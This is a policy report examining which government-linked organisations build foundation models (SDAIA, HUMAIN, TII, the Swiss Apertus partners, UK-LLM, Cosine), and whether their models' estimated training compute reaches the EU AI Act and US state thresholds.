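# Foundation models built by governments: do compute thresholds and provider obligations reach them?

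## Which models governments have built, and what makes a developer part of the state

A foundation model is a large AI model that many different applications are built on. Private companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build the best-known ones, but governments have built some too. Since 2023 a research institute of the Abu Dhabi government has published a family of language models called Falcon. A Saudi public authority developed the Arabic model ALLaM, and in 2025 a new company set up by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund took over the project. In Switzerland two public universities and the national supercomputing centre train a model called Apertus. In Britain a university team and a private start-up both use Isambard-AI, a government-funded supercomputer in Bristol.

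Over the same years, lawmakers began to write rules for whoever makes such models. Many of these rules apply only above a set amount of training computation, and they place their duties on a "developer" or a "provider". For several reasons, they may not constrain a government that trains a model. The model may fall below the threshold. The law may exempt public bodies, or define the developer in a way that leaves them out. Or the rule may apply, but no authority has the power to enforce it against a state. To tell which reason applies, one has to know who the government developer is, because "the government built it" covers arrangements that have little in common.

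### Models, weights and thresholds

Training a model means adjusting a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model becomes good at a task such as predicting the next word of a text. Parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size, so a "7B" model has seven billion parameters. A foundation model learns from broad data rather than from examples of a single task, so people can later adapt it to many tasks. In EU law, the term for a foundation model is "general-purpose AI model". Falcon, ALLaM and Apertus began as large language models (LLMs), which are foundation models that work with text.

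Pre-training is the long first stage, in which the model is trained on trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words). Fine-tuning is a much shorter, later stage in which the developer trains the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples so that it follows instructions or handles a particular subject. Post-training is the general name for everything done after pre-training. Continued pre-training falls between pre-training and fine-tuning. A developer takes a model that somebody has already pre-trained and trains it on another large body of text, often in a language that was scarce in the original data.

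A government can announce a national model after training one from scratch or after tuning somebody else's open model. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a white paper that the Association for Computing Machinery issued for governments, rates training from scratch as the route that gives the most control and needs the most money, machines and staff. Tuning an open model costs far less. The government then owns the adapted weights, but it may be unable to inspect the base model's data and training.

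A model is open-weight if its developer lets people download the trained parameters, even if the licence limits its use. People can then run copies on their own machines, where the developer cannot control them. Lu and colleagues point out that most models called "open-source" are only open-weight, because their developers withhold details of the data and the training process. A few developers publish the data and code as well. Others keep the weights private and offer free or paid access through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send requests to a model on the developer's computers.

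Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies. Under the EU AI Act, for example, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to carry "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. Compute is a rough stand-in for capability, but it appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model.

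Under the Act, the responsible party is the "provider", meaning the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Laws elsewhere mostly use the term "developer" and define it in their own ways. In the Act's definition, "has it developed" covers a client that commissions a model but trains nothing itself, and "under its own name" refers to the label on the product. Both phrases are relevant to what has happened in Saudi Arabia.

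### How far "government" stretches

Governments usually build models as part of a sovereign AI program, a plan to give a country models, computing power or data under its own control. Because these programs rely on many kinds of organisation, Lu and colleagues define "government" broadly. Their definition covers government bodies, state-backed research and public-sector entities such as AI Singapore and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, and partnerships with private firms in which the government has enough contractual, regulatory or strategic leverage to make national objectives prevail. They also define "building" broadly, as strategic ownership and control over how a model develops, so the work itself can be done by a ministry, a national laboratory, a state-owned enterprise, a joint venture or a private company under effective government influence.

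This makes sense for the paper's purpose, which is to advise ministries that want a model to serve national aims. The paper draws on its authors' own work on Apertus and on SEA-LION, a set of models for South East Asian languages that the Singapore government funds. Such a ministry cares about influence and can be relaxed about legal form. A regulator, however, has to address a letter, and as a last resort a fine, to a particular legal person, and a company register does not show who has "sufficient leverage". Read broadly, the phrase might cover any contractor with one large government customer. If the regulator counted only ministries and agencies, it would leave out most of the organisations that people have in mind when they talk about state-built AI.

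This report therefore uses the narrower term "state developer" for a public authority, government research institute or state-owned company that trains a foundation model. A public machine is a supercomputer that a government pays for and allocates to users. Using one does not make an organisation a state developer, and a state developer can do all its training on rented private hardware. The six organisations in the table below range from a public authority to a venture-backed start-up.

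| Developer | Legal form and owner | Main funder | Training machine | Main models | Release and latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) | Public authority of the Saudi state | The authority itself | Not stated on the model card | ALLaM, 7B to 70B (2023 to early 2025) | Commercial clouds, then open weights for a 7B version; HUMAIN took over the project in May 2025 |
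| Technology Innovation Institute (TII) | Research institute within an Abu Dhabi government council | Abu Dhabi government | Rented from Amazon Web Services for the early models | Falcon 40B (May 2023) to Falcon-Emirati (October 2026) | Open weights for the main models; new releases in October 2026 |
| HUMAIN | Company of the Saudi sovereign wealth fund | The fund, with outside capital now sought | Not stated; HUMAIN's own infrastructure serves the model | ALLaM 34B (August 2025); humain-m3, commissioned (September 2026) | ALLaM 34B as a hosted chat service; humain-m3 in preview with open weights planned |
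| Apertus partners | Two Swiss public universities and the national computing centre | Swiss public money | Alps, a public machine | Apertus (September 2025), Apertus 1.5 | Open weights, data and code |
| UK-LLM | University project led by University College London | Publicly funded compute, with NVIDIA as partner | Isambard-AI and an NVIDIA cloud platform | Caernarfon 3B; Welsh model (announced September 2025) | Welsh model through an API, with wider availability planned |
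| Cosine | Private company | Private investors, plus a government award of compute | Isambard-AI, a public machine | Lumen Sovereign | Planned; launch due in early 2027 |

Lu and colleagues also mention Malaysia's ILMU and the Arabic model Jais. A second Abu Dhabi institute, IFM, released six models with their training data and code in September 2026, according to Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026).

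### ALLaM, from a Saudi authority to a Saudi company

SDAIA is the clearest case of a government body that trained a foundation model. Its National Center for Artificial Intelligence developed ALLaM, which the authority piloted as a chat application in May 2023. *HUMAIN Chat goes live powered by ALLaM 34B LLM*, from Middle East AI News, describes the later involvement of American companies. In 2024 the centre produced versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters based on Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. IBM began offering ALLaM on its watsonx platform that May, and Microsoft added another version to its Azure cloud in September.

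Early in 2025 the centre published a 7B version on Hugging Face, a website where developers share model weights. This version was not derived from Llama. Its model card (the fact sheet that accompanies published weights), HUMAIN's *ALLaM-7B-Instruct-preview*, states that it was trained from scratch, first on 4 trillion tokens of English and then on 1.2 trillion of mixed Arabic and English, an order meant to add Arabic without losing the English. The card lists the national centre as developer and SDAIA as funder, but does not name the machine used for training. According to an anonymous website, Arabic Agentic AI's *ALLaM*, the version on Azure was trained on Microsoft's infrastructure. That would mean a ministry-level body trained its national model on a foreign company's computers, which is plausible, but one unsigned page is weak evidence.

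In May 2025 the Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's $900 billion sovereign wealth fund, established a company called HUMAIN. According to Middle East AI News, HUMAIN then formally took ownership of the ALLaM brand and development project, in collaboration with SDAIA. On Hugging Face, the 7B weights are now under HUMAIN's account, but the model card still credits SDAIA's centre and the sample code still points to an older account in ALLaM's name. If a rule assigns legal duties according to whose name a product carries, an administrative change of this kind can move those duties from the body that trained the model to the one that now offers it, even if the weights stay the same.

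HUMAIN released its first ALLaM model, the 34B version, on 25 August 2025 in a chat application, HUMAIN Chat, at first only for users in Saudi Arabia. Accounts of the model's origin differ. In its launch statement, HUMAIN (2025) wrote both that the model builds on earlier ones from SDAIA's centre and that a team of more than 120 specialists had built it from the ground up. Middle East AI News calls it the first ALLaM that HUMAIN built, trained from scratch. *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, which tested the chat service from the outside, says that SDAIA introduced the model family and HUMAIN "adopted" its most capable member. A good part of the work probably began at SDAIA, because HUMAIN was little more than three months old when the model appeared, and collecting the data, pre-training 34 billion parameters and refining the result with 600 outside experts would normally take longer.

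Since then the company has relied more on models built by others. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, told Martin (2026), in *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI*, that ALLaM had used about 4,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training), compared with hundreds of thousands at OpenAI. He named shortages of researchers and computing power as the two obstacles to building a frontier model. In the short term, he sees open-weight models as the route to sovereignty. An American company, Reflection AI, is helping HUMAIN's staff improve ALLaM.

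The clearest product of this approach is humain-m3, which HUMAIN (2026) unveiled on 3 September 2026. According to the announcement, which GDN Online carried, HUMAIN commissioned the model and MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, delivered it; the headline names MiniMax as the developer. The model has 428 billion parameters in a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token. It is based on MiniMax's M3, with further pre-training on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic. Researchers could immediately use a preview on HUMAIN Node, the company's platform for renting access to models. The weights were to follow under MiniMax's licence after safety training, with October as the target. Middle East AI News (2026) presents the model as a complement to ALLaM, which HUMAIN continues to develop.

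HUMAIN, a state-owned company, has put its name on a model that MiniMax, a private foreign firm, trained. If the developer is whoever ran the training, then it is MiniMax, and no state developer is involved. The phrase "has it developed" in the European definition points toward HUMAIN instead. The ambiguity may well recur. In November 2026, *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027* (Alhamawi, 2026) reported that an open-weight model with 3 trillion parameters, billed as the world's largest, would be available in Saudi Arabia in December. HUMAIN Node offers models from many developers, so availability in the kingdom is no evidence that HUMAIN trained it.

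### Falcon and the Abu Dhabi research council

Falcon's maker, the Technology Innovation Institute, is a research centre that has remained part of the Advanced Technology Research Council, an Abu Dhabi government body. The institute trained Falcon 40B on a trillion tokens and released its weights in May 2023. Reuters' *Abu Dhabi makes its Falcon 40B AI model open source* (2023) noted that both researchers and companies could use the model, while most comparable models had non-commercial licences. The institute released a much larger model, Falcon 180B, that September.

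The Reuters report shows close ties between the institute and the rest of the emirate's government. The council's secretary general, Faisal Al Bannai, also chaired EDGE, the state's defence technology group, and the council's commercial investment arm, VentureOne, offered to back business ideas that came out of Falcon. The council wants more than research from the institute, which would matter under any law that exempts models made purely for scientific purposes.

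After 2023 the institute turned toward smaller models. In January 2026 it released Falcon-H1R 7B, built for reasoning tasks, and Falcon-H1 Arabic, whose largest version has 34 billion parameters. Its chief AI researcher, Hakim Hacid, said in Technology Innovation Institute's *Big leap for UAE's homegrown AI* (2026) that it had deliberately put efficiency ahead of scale. The October 2026 releases continue in that direction. *Falcon-Emirati* (Alsuwaidi, 2026) introduced a language model for the Emirati dialect and culture, and a day later *Introducing Falcon ASR* (Muneer, Saraf and Gundluru, 2026) presented a speech model. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported three models in that launch in *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026). Of the six developers, the institute has the longest unbroken record of releases, and its legal form is about as close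 to government as a research body's can be.

Falcon's developer, which the Abu Dhabi government owned, trained the first Falcon models on machines rented from Amazon Web Services, the American cloud company. The government owned the weights but not the hardware.

### Apertus and the Swiss universities

Public institutions are involved in every stage of Apertus. Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, develop it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and train it on the centre's Alps supercomputer in Lugano. The first version appeared in September 2025. According to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*, its successor handles images and audio as well as text and is better at reasoning and using tools, and a separate suite of 16 compact models serves users with modest hardware. The partners publish the weights, training data and code under the Apache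 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use.

Three academics lead Apertus: Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich, and Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut of EPFL. Schlag says the aim is trustworthy, transparent AI that organisations can build on, not competition with private companies' frontier models. Public authorities also use the model. The canton of Ticino runs an in-house translation service on it so that sensitive government documents need not pass through a commercial provider.

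Apertus is developed under the name of the Swiss AI Initiative, a programme shared by several institutions, so it may be unclear who the developer is in legal terms. A foreign regulator with a question about the model might write to ETH Zurich, EPFL or both, and may still have to establish which of them placed it on the market. SDAIA and HUMAIN raise a similar difficulty because one succeeded the other. The Swiss difficulty comes from partnership and would exist even if every partner were private.

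### Two British projects on one supercomputer

Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, cost the British government £225 million. Outside teams, not public servants, train models on it using allocations of computing time. These teams can be very different from one another, as two of them show.

UK-LLM, led by University College London (UCL), began in 2023 as BritLLM. It joined the technical trials of Isambard-AI in the summer of 2024, before the full machine went live. One of its earlier models, Caernarfon 3B, covers English, Irish, Welsh and Scottish Gaelic. Gen AI Hub's *UK unveils Sovereign AI collaboration designed for its languages and public services* calls it the first LLM trained solely on British compute. UCL made the Welsh model that Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced in September 2025 with Bangor University and the American chip company NVIDIA. Bangor University's *Reaching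 Across the Isles* explains that the team post-trained two existing NVIDIA models, with 49 and 9 billion parameters, rather than pre-training its own. The larger of the two is derived from Meta's Llama.

Welsh text is scarce, so the team used two further models, one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to translate more than 30 million entries of NVIDIA's English training data. It ran the translation and training on hundreds of Isambard-AI chips and a cluster it accessed through an NVIDIA cloud platform. Nscale, a British cloud company, was to offer the resulting model through an API. The model serves a public purpose, and the government can fairly claim it as a product of its investment. But American companies had already done most of the computation that went into the weights, for purposes unrelated to Wales.

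Cosine is a private company. Three founders started it in 2022, and it has raised about $8 million from investors including the venture capital firm Lakestar. In April 2026 the government's £500 million Sovereign AI programme chose it as one of the first companies to support, giving it computing time on Isambard-AI. Cosine plans to use that time to train Lumen Sovereign, a model for banks, defence contractors and other organisations that cannot send their data abroad. Eleven institutions, including BT, HSBC and BAE Systems, signed memoranda of understanding to help shape the model, though The Next Web's *Britain’s Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE* noted at the time that these were not contracts. Vodafone Business joined the coalition in July, according to Mobile News' *Vodafone backs AI platform to keep government data off foreign systems*.

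In December 2026 Lumen Sovereign did not yet exist as a product. Cosine's page *The Sovereign Frontier Model* still calls it "planned", with early access for coalition members in the last quarter of 2026 and a commercial launch in the first quarter of 2027. The date has slipped since June, when the company spoke of deployment by the end of 2026.

The two accounts also differ on how the model is trained, which matters more for regulation. In June Cosine promised a model built from scratch, not one fine-tuned from an open-source base. Its roadmap describes an "expert-expansion CPT phase" that yields a checkpoint of a trillion parameters, of which 49.2 billion are active at a time. CPT usually stands for continued pre-training, which starts from existing weights. Those could be Cosine's own, in which case the June description holds. If they came from another developer, Lumen Sovereign would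 resemble the Welsh model and humain-m3 more than Apertus, and anyone measuring it against a compute threshold would have to decide whether to count the earlier developer's training too.

### Four tests that give different answers

People may call a model "state-built" on any of four grounds. The first is ownership, where the state holds the developer by statute or through shares. The second is control, where the state can direct the developer's decisions, for instance by appointing its head or ordering a change of plan. The third is state funding, and the fourth is training on a state-owned computer. These grounds seldom coincide in the six cases here, so a rule can't treat them as interchangeable.

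| Developer | Does the state own it? | Does the state control it? | Does the state fund it? | Is the machine public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDAIA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| TII | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, for the early Falcon models |
| HUMAIN | Yes, through PIF | Yes; the Crown Prince is chairman | Largely | A state-owned company's, at least for serving |
| Apertus partners | Yes, as public universities | Academics run the project | Yes | Yes |
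| UK-LLM | No; British universities govern themselves | Academics run the project | In part | In part |
| Cosine | No | No sign of it | Through computing time | Yes |

ALLaM is the best argument against relying on legal form, because it moved from a public authority to a company within a few months while its purpose stayed the same. A law that exempted public authorities, or one that applied only to companies, would not have covered the model in April 2025 but would have covered it in June. HUMAIN's launch statement still presented ALLaM as a national undertaking, and the OECD policy database entry *HumAIn* (2026) lists the company as Saudi Arabia's national AI company and the flagship of its AI infrastructure under the Vision 2030 economic plan.

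Control did not obviously change either. A speaker's biography in Webex's *Momentum & AI* describes HUMAIN as owned by PIF and chaired by the Crown Prince. When Martin asked whether the company would raise its data-centre targets, Amin gave commercial reasons for holding back, then added that if His Royal Highness asked for more speed, "I will absolutely accelerate." The remark was about data centres, not model training, and Amin had reason to be polite about a royal chairman. Even so, it is unusually direct evidence of who has the final say, which a share register would not show.

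Cosine is a private company with private owners, but it uses a public computer under a government programme with "sovereign" in its name. Ordinary law applies to it as it would to any start-up. A rule based on who owns the hardware would treat Cosine as an arm of the British state and would miss the first Falcon models, which a government institute trained on Amazon's hardware. The computing time may give the government leverage over Cosine, which Lu and colleagues require before they count a private partner as part of "government". How much leverage depends on the conditions attached to the allocation and on whether anybody enforces them.

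Apertus differs from a state company in that the state has ownership without direct control. The Swiss Confederation owns the universities and the public pays for the computer, but professors decide what to train and what to publish. A minister who wanted a different model would have a harder time getting one than the chairman of HUMAIN would. Funding is too broad a test of whether a developer is part of the state. It would include nearly every university laboratory in Europe, UK-LLM included, and any company with a large enough grant.

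This leaves ownership and control as the serious candidates. Ownership is easy to check but also easy to rearrange. Control is closer to what people worry about when they ask whether a government is bound by the same rules as a company, but an outsider usually has to infer it from appointments, habits and remarks in interviews. A legal definition might sensibly start from majority ownership or public-law status and let a regulator use other evidence to show control where the formal structure looks misleading. Competition law and sanctions law already treat corporate groups in roughly this way.

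Whichever test is used, a developer's status can change. HUMAIN wants to list its shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029, and *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026) links the plan to pressure on PIF's companies to draw less on state money. Martin already describes PIF as HUMAIN's largest shareholder, which leaves open whether there are others. Hancock also reports that G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company backed by a sovereign fund, has held preliminary talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. A listing or sale could turn a state-owned developer into a private one between two versions of the same model. The state could still keep its influence through the chairmanship, a veto over strategy, or its position as a customer the company depends on.

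## How much compute state models used, set against the legal thresholds

Who owns a developer matters under a compute threshold only if one of its models is large enough to reach it. Government-built foundation models are big projects for a university or a ministry but small compared with the largest commercial models. Where published figures allow an estimate, the largest models from state developers used between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. In that range, the EU AI Act will normally treat a model as general-purpose without presuming systemic risk. The American state laws start at 10^26 FLOP.

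### Where the estimates come from

Many developers do not publish their training compute. They do usually publish how many parameters a model has and how many tokens they trained it on, and those two numbers are enough for a rough estimate:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

The 6 is the number of operations needed per parameter per token. When a model processes a token, it multiplies each parameter by a number from the previous layer of the network and adds the result to a running total, which takes 2 FLOP. This forward pass ends in a prediction of the next token. The training algorithm then measures how wrong the prediction was and works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change. This backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass, because every parameter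 is used in two calculations. One carries the error back to the previous layer, and the other works out the correction to the parameter. Each calculation takes 2 FLOP, so the backward pass adds 4 and brings the total to 6.

The formula leaves out some smaller operations, chiefly the part of the attention mechanism that compares each token with the others in the same passage. In *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) wrote a short script that counts those as well. It gives 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP for the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model, against 6.3 × 10^24 from 6ND. This 7 per cent gap hardly matters when the legal thresholds are a factor of 10 or 100 apart, but it could matter for a model close to one of them. A model like Apertus 70B would cross 10^25 FLOP after about 22 trillion tokens by the script's count, and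 after about 24 trillion by the formula.

For a mixture-of-experts model, N has to be the number of active parameters, not the total, because each token passes through only some of them. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz et al., 2025) uses the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 as its yardstick for a national model. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, about 37 billion of them active, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. With the active parameters, 6ND gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the 3.0 × 10^24 assumed in the paper. With the total, it gives 6 × 10^25, which is six times the European systemic-risk threshold, although the model used only about a third of the threshold amount. For the same reason, the three trillion parameters of the model that HUMAIN advertised for December 2026 are almost no guide to its compute.

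### The thresholds and the models

Three compute thresholds recur in current law. The European Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as an indicative criterion for whether a model is general-purpose, along with the kind of output the model can generate. The AI Act presumes systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP, which brings further duties on testing and security. California's SB 53 and similar US state laws use 10^26 FLOP.

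| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 7 billion | 5.2 trillion | 2.2 × 10^23 | 2% |
| Falcon 40B | 40 billion | 1 trillion | 2.4 × 10^23 | 2% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 8 billion | 19 trillion | 9.1 × 10^23 | 9% |
| ALLaM 34B | 34 billion | Unknown | 1.1 × 10^24 if it used as many tokens as the 7B | 11% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 34 billion | 18 trillion | 3.7 × 10^24 | 37% |
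| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 | 38% |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.74 × 10^24 (developers' figure) | 67% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 70 billion | 17 trillion | 7.1 to 7.6 × 10^24 | 71–76% |

Apart from the developers' own figure for Apertus 70B, these are estimates of pre-training compute. They leave out post-training, which developers seldom quantify.

All the models in the table are above the lowest threshold, though the two smallest each used little more than twice that amount of compute. The ALLaM 7B figure is for the version that SDAIA's centre trained from scratch, on 5.2 trillion tokens according to HUMAIN's model card. SDAIA's earlier ALLaM models started from Llama 2, so any figure for them would have to include the compute Meta used to train Llama 2 or come with a reason for leaving it out.

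Parameter count alone is a poor guide to training compute, as the two Falcon models with the most training compute in the table show. The Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion tokens, according to its 2023 paper *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*. It trained the later Falcon-H1-34B, which has less than a fifth as many parameters, on 18 trillion tokens, so the two runs used almost the same amount of compute. The institute's statement that it had put efficiency ahead of scale is therefore true of the size of its models but much less true of its largest training runs. The specialised models it released in October 2026 probably needed less compute than these general ones.

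Apertus comes closest to the systemic-risk threshold. CSCS (2026) announced version 1.5 on 24 July 2026. According to EPFL's technical report, the team continued pre-training from the 2025 weights, using 2 trillion more tokens of text, images and audio for the 70B model and 4 trillion more for the 8B. Swiss AI's model card, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, gives cumulative totals of 17 and 19 trillion tokens respectively. For the 70B model, that comes to 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP by the simple formula, or 7.6 × 10^24 by scaling up the more detailed count from the first version. The true figure is probably a little higher, because version 1.5 was also trained to handle passages of up to 262,144 tokens, and attention requires more compute per token in longer passages.

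At that rate, Apertus could cross 10^25 without a single very large run, because the AI Act counts cumulative training compute. Training the same 70B weights on another 5 to 7 trillion tokens would be enough. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that the official roadmap includes Apertus 2.0 in 2027. If the team keeps building on the existing weights, ordinary updates could bring a public university project into the European systemic-risk category. Starting over with a new model of the same size would presumably reset the count.

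### HUMAIN's models

No public token count is known for ALLaM 34B, but the 6ND formula gives the number of tokens it would need to reach each threshold. A model with 34 billion parameters passes the lowest threshold, 10^23 FLOP, after about 490 billion tokens, less than a tenth of what SDAIA used for the 7B version. If HUMAIN trained ALLaM 34B from scratch, as its launch statement implies, the model almost certainly passed that threshold. To reach 10^25 FLOP, it would have needed about 49 trillion tokens, more than three times the first Apertus dataset.

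HUMAIN's hardware does not rule out a training set of 49 trillion tokens. Its chief executive put ALLaM's needs at about 4,000 GPUs. If those were recent NVIDIA chips running at the speed achieved in training Apertus, they could perform 10^25 operations in about three months. The limited supply of Arabic text is stronger evidence against such a large total. *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (2026), a paper by DatologyAI, which prepares training data for others, counts 63.5 billion tokens of Arabic in FineWeb2, a large public collection of web text outside English. Training a 34B model on all of that Arabic once would take about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. A developer who wants a good Arabic model will therefore run out of Arabic long before its compute reaches a legal threshold, and has to fill the rest of the training set with English, computer code or machine-made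 text. SDAIA used English in this way for the 7B model. A total of 49 trillion tokens is therefore possible for ALLaM 34B but very unlikely.

Compute estimates are less informative for humain-m3, which HUMAIN commissioned from MiniMax. A trillion tokens of additional Arabic training would have taken about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP if all of the model's 428 billion parameters were active. Because it is a mixture-of-experts model, only some are active for each token, so the training done for HUMAIN probably used a small fraction of that. Whether the finished model exceeds 10^25 FLOP depends on how much compute MiniMax had already used to train the M3 base.

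### What public machines could train

State models have so far been small enough to stay out of the strictest categories. Their developers may have chosen to keep them small, or may have lacked the means to train larger ones. The Apertus run helps show which, because its developers published both the operations and the machine time. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report around 6 million GPU-hours for the main run, where a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. The chips were NVIDIA GH200s, which combine a graphics processor and an ordinary processor in one package. Dividing the run's 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP by 6 million GPU-hours gives about 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour. The paper's measured speed of 723 tokens per second per chip, with 4,096 chips in use, gives nearly the same rate.

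Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips of the same type. Alps has 10,752 (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026, *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*). If either machine did nothing else, it would reach the thresholds in the following times.

| Training compute | GPU-hours needed | All of Isambard-AI | All of Alps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 89,000 | 16 hours | 8 hours |
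| 10^25 FLOP | 8.9 million | 68 days | 35 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 89 million | Nearly two years | About 11 months |

These times assume that a larger run would be as efficient per chip as Apertus's, but it might not be, because efficiency usually falls as chips are added. On 4,096 chips, Apertus's training was 80 per cent as efficient as on 32. The 6 million GPU-hours also exclude breakdowns, restarts and the slow early weeks. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that repeating the run would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 chips, or nearly 9 million GPU-hours. Increasing the times above by the same proportion, Isambard-AI would need about 100 days to reach 10^25 and Alps about 50.

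Lower-precision number formats could shorten these times because they are faster than the 16-bit format Apertus used. Partway through training the 8B model, the team switched to an 8-bit format and gained 26 per cent in speed. After another 300 billion tokens the model's errors began to rise, and the team switched back. Its later work on a modified design was more stable, so the next public run may well get more computation from each chip per second.

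Both countries could therefore train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP on machines they already own. Switzerland would need about a tenth of a year's capacity on Alps, and Britain about a fifth of a year's capacity on Isambard-AI. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would occupy an entire national machine for one to three years, by which time the model might be out of date.

The practical obstacle is that other users also need the machines. Alps also runs weather and climate models and general scientific simulations. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* counts about 1,000 projects on Isambard-AI in its first year and reports that every call for access drew more applications than it could satisfy. By June 2026, the British programme that supports start-ups had received more than 200 applications in three months, requesting a total of over 67 million GPU-hours, according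 to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Running continuously, Isambard-AI can supply at most about 48 million GPU-hours a year.

Administrators set these limits and can change them. Coles and colleagues describe how CSCS can move parts of Alps from one group of users to another by relabelling them in software. It did this during the Apertus campaign, temporarily adding chips so that the team could meet its release deadlines. A government that wanted a larger model could therefore reassign chips from other users without first buying more.

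Malagon and colleagues calculate that, without such a machine, Brazil or Mexico could buy the hardware and electricity for a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP for $8 million to $14 million. They assume that each NVIDIA H100 chip sustains 55 per cent of its theoretical 8-bit speed, about three and a half times the rate that Apertus achieved. At the Apertus rate, the cost would be closer to $30 million to $50 million, still within the $52 million that the paper treats as affordable for one national project.

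### British start-ups and their allocations

The British government's grants of computing time are too small to reach 10^25 FLOP. It offers each start-up up to 1 million GPU-hours, according to *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, the April 2026 press release that named Cosine among six recipients. At the Apertus rate, that is 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Malagon and colleagues quote a theoretical 8-bit peak for the H100, which is essentially the graphics half of a GH200. Even at that peak, a million hours would yield about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, and no real training run comes near it. While the limit stands, a start-up could pass 10^25 only by adding compute from elsewhere, including the compute already used to train someone else's model that it builds on.

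Cosine received half the maximum. The press release does not list individual awards, but Cosine's *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026) gives a budget of 500,000 GPU-hours on GH200 chips, and Tech.eu's *Cosine goes from benchmark leader to cornerstone of UK sovereign AI strategy* (2026) reports the same figure. That corresponds to about 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP, more than five times the lowest European threshold and about a twentieth of the systemic-risk threshold.

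The budget also suggests that Lumen Sovereign is not being built from scratch, which Cosine's public statements had left unclear. With the 49.2 billion active parameters in the company's roadmap, 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP is enough for about 1.9 trillion training tokens. That is an eighth of what Apertus 70B used and very little for a model with a trillion parameters in total. The announcement also describes "upcycling" a "known-good" mixture-of-experts architecture, and upcycling usually means enlarging an already trained model. It also includes a planned stage of "instruction recovery", which makes sense only if the starting model could follow instructions before Cosine changed it. So Lumen Sovereign probably builds on earlier training that the 500,000 hours do not include. If the base resembled DeepSeek-V3 in scale, the total would be around 4 × 10^24 FLOP, mostly from the base.

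UK-LLM has used more than half a million GPU-hours, according to the University of Bristol, a total similar to Cosine's. But it spread that time over a research programme, so no single model can have received all of it. Its Caernarfon 3B model would need about 5.6 trillion training tokens to reach even 10^23 FLOP.

The University of Bristol describes Pleiades 2, a model on Isambard-AI from the start-up Prima Mente, as having 100 billion parameters and being trained on 80 trillion tokens of biological data to distinguish types of Alzheimer's disease. Using the 6ND formula, those numbers imply 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the systemic-risk threshold and more than any model in the table. But the university also gives the company's allocation as 1 million GPU-hours, which could supply only about a fortieth of that compute. The figures cannot all describe one completed run of an ordinary dense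 model. Pleiades 2 might be a mixture-of-experts model with only 2 or 3 billion active parameters, or 80 trillion tokens might be the size of the data collection rather than the amount used in training. In either case, the GPU-hours are better evidence, because they set a physical limit on the compute used. An authority with access to a public machine's usage records could use them to check what developers report.

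### Below the threshold, but how capable?

Compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do, so state models that stay below the thresholds may still warrant concern.

DeepSeek-V3's developer, for example, used about a tenth of the compute that outside estimates give for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Those estimates put GPT-4 above the European systemic-risk threshold, while DeepSeek-V3 was at about a third of it. Malagon and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 had an overall quality score of 80 from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in 2025, higher than any other open-weight model and within about 10 percentage points of OpenAI's newer GPT-4o. So a model can come close to the best of its time with a fraction of the compute. This does not mean that Apertus is near the frontier, because much depends on how well a developer uses its compute. But being below a threshold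 does not prove that a state developer's model is harmless.

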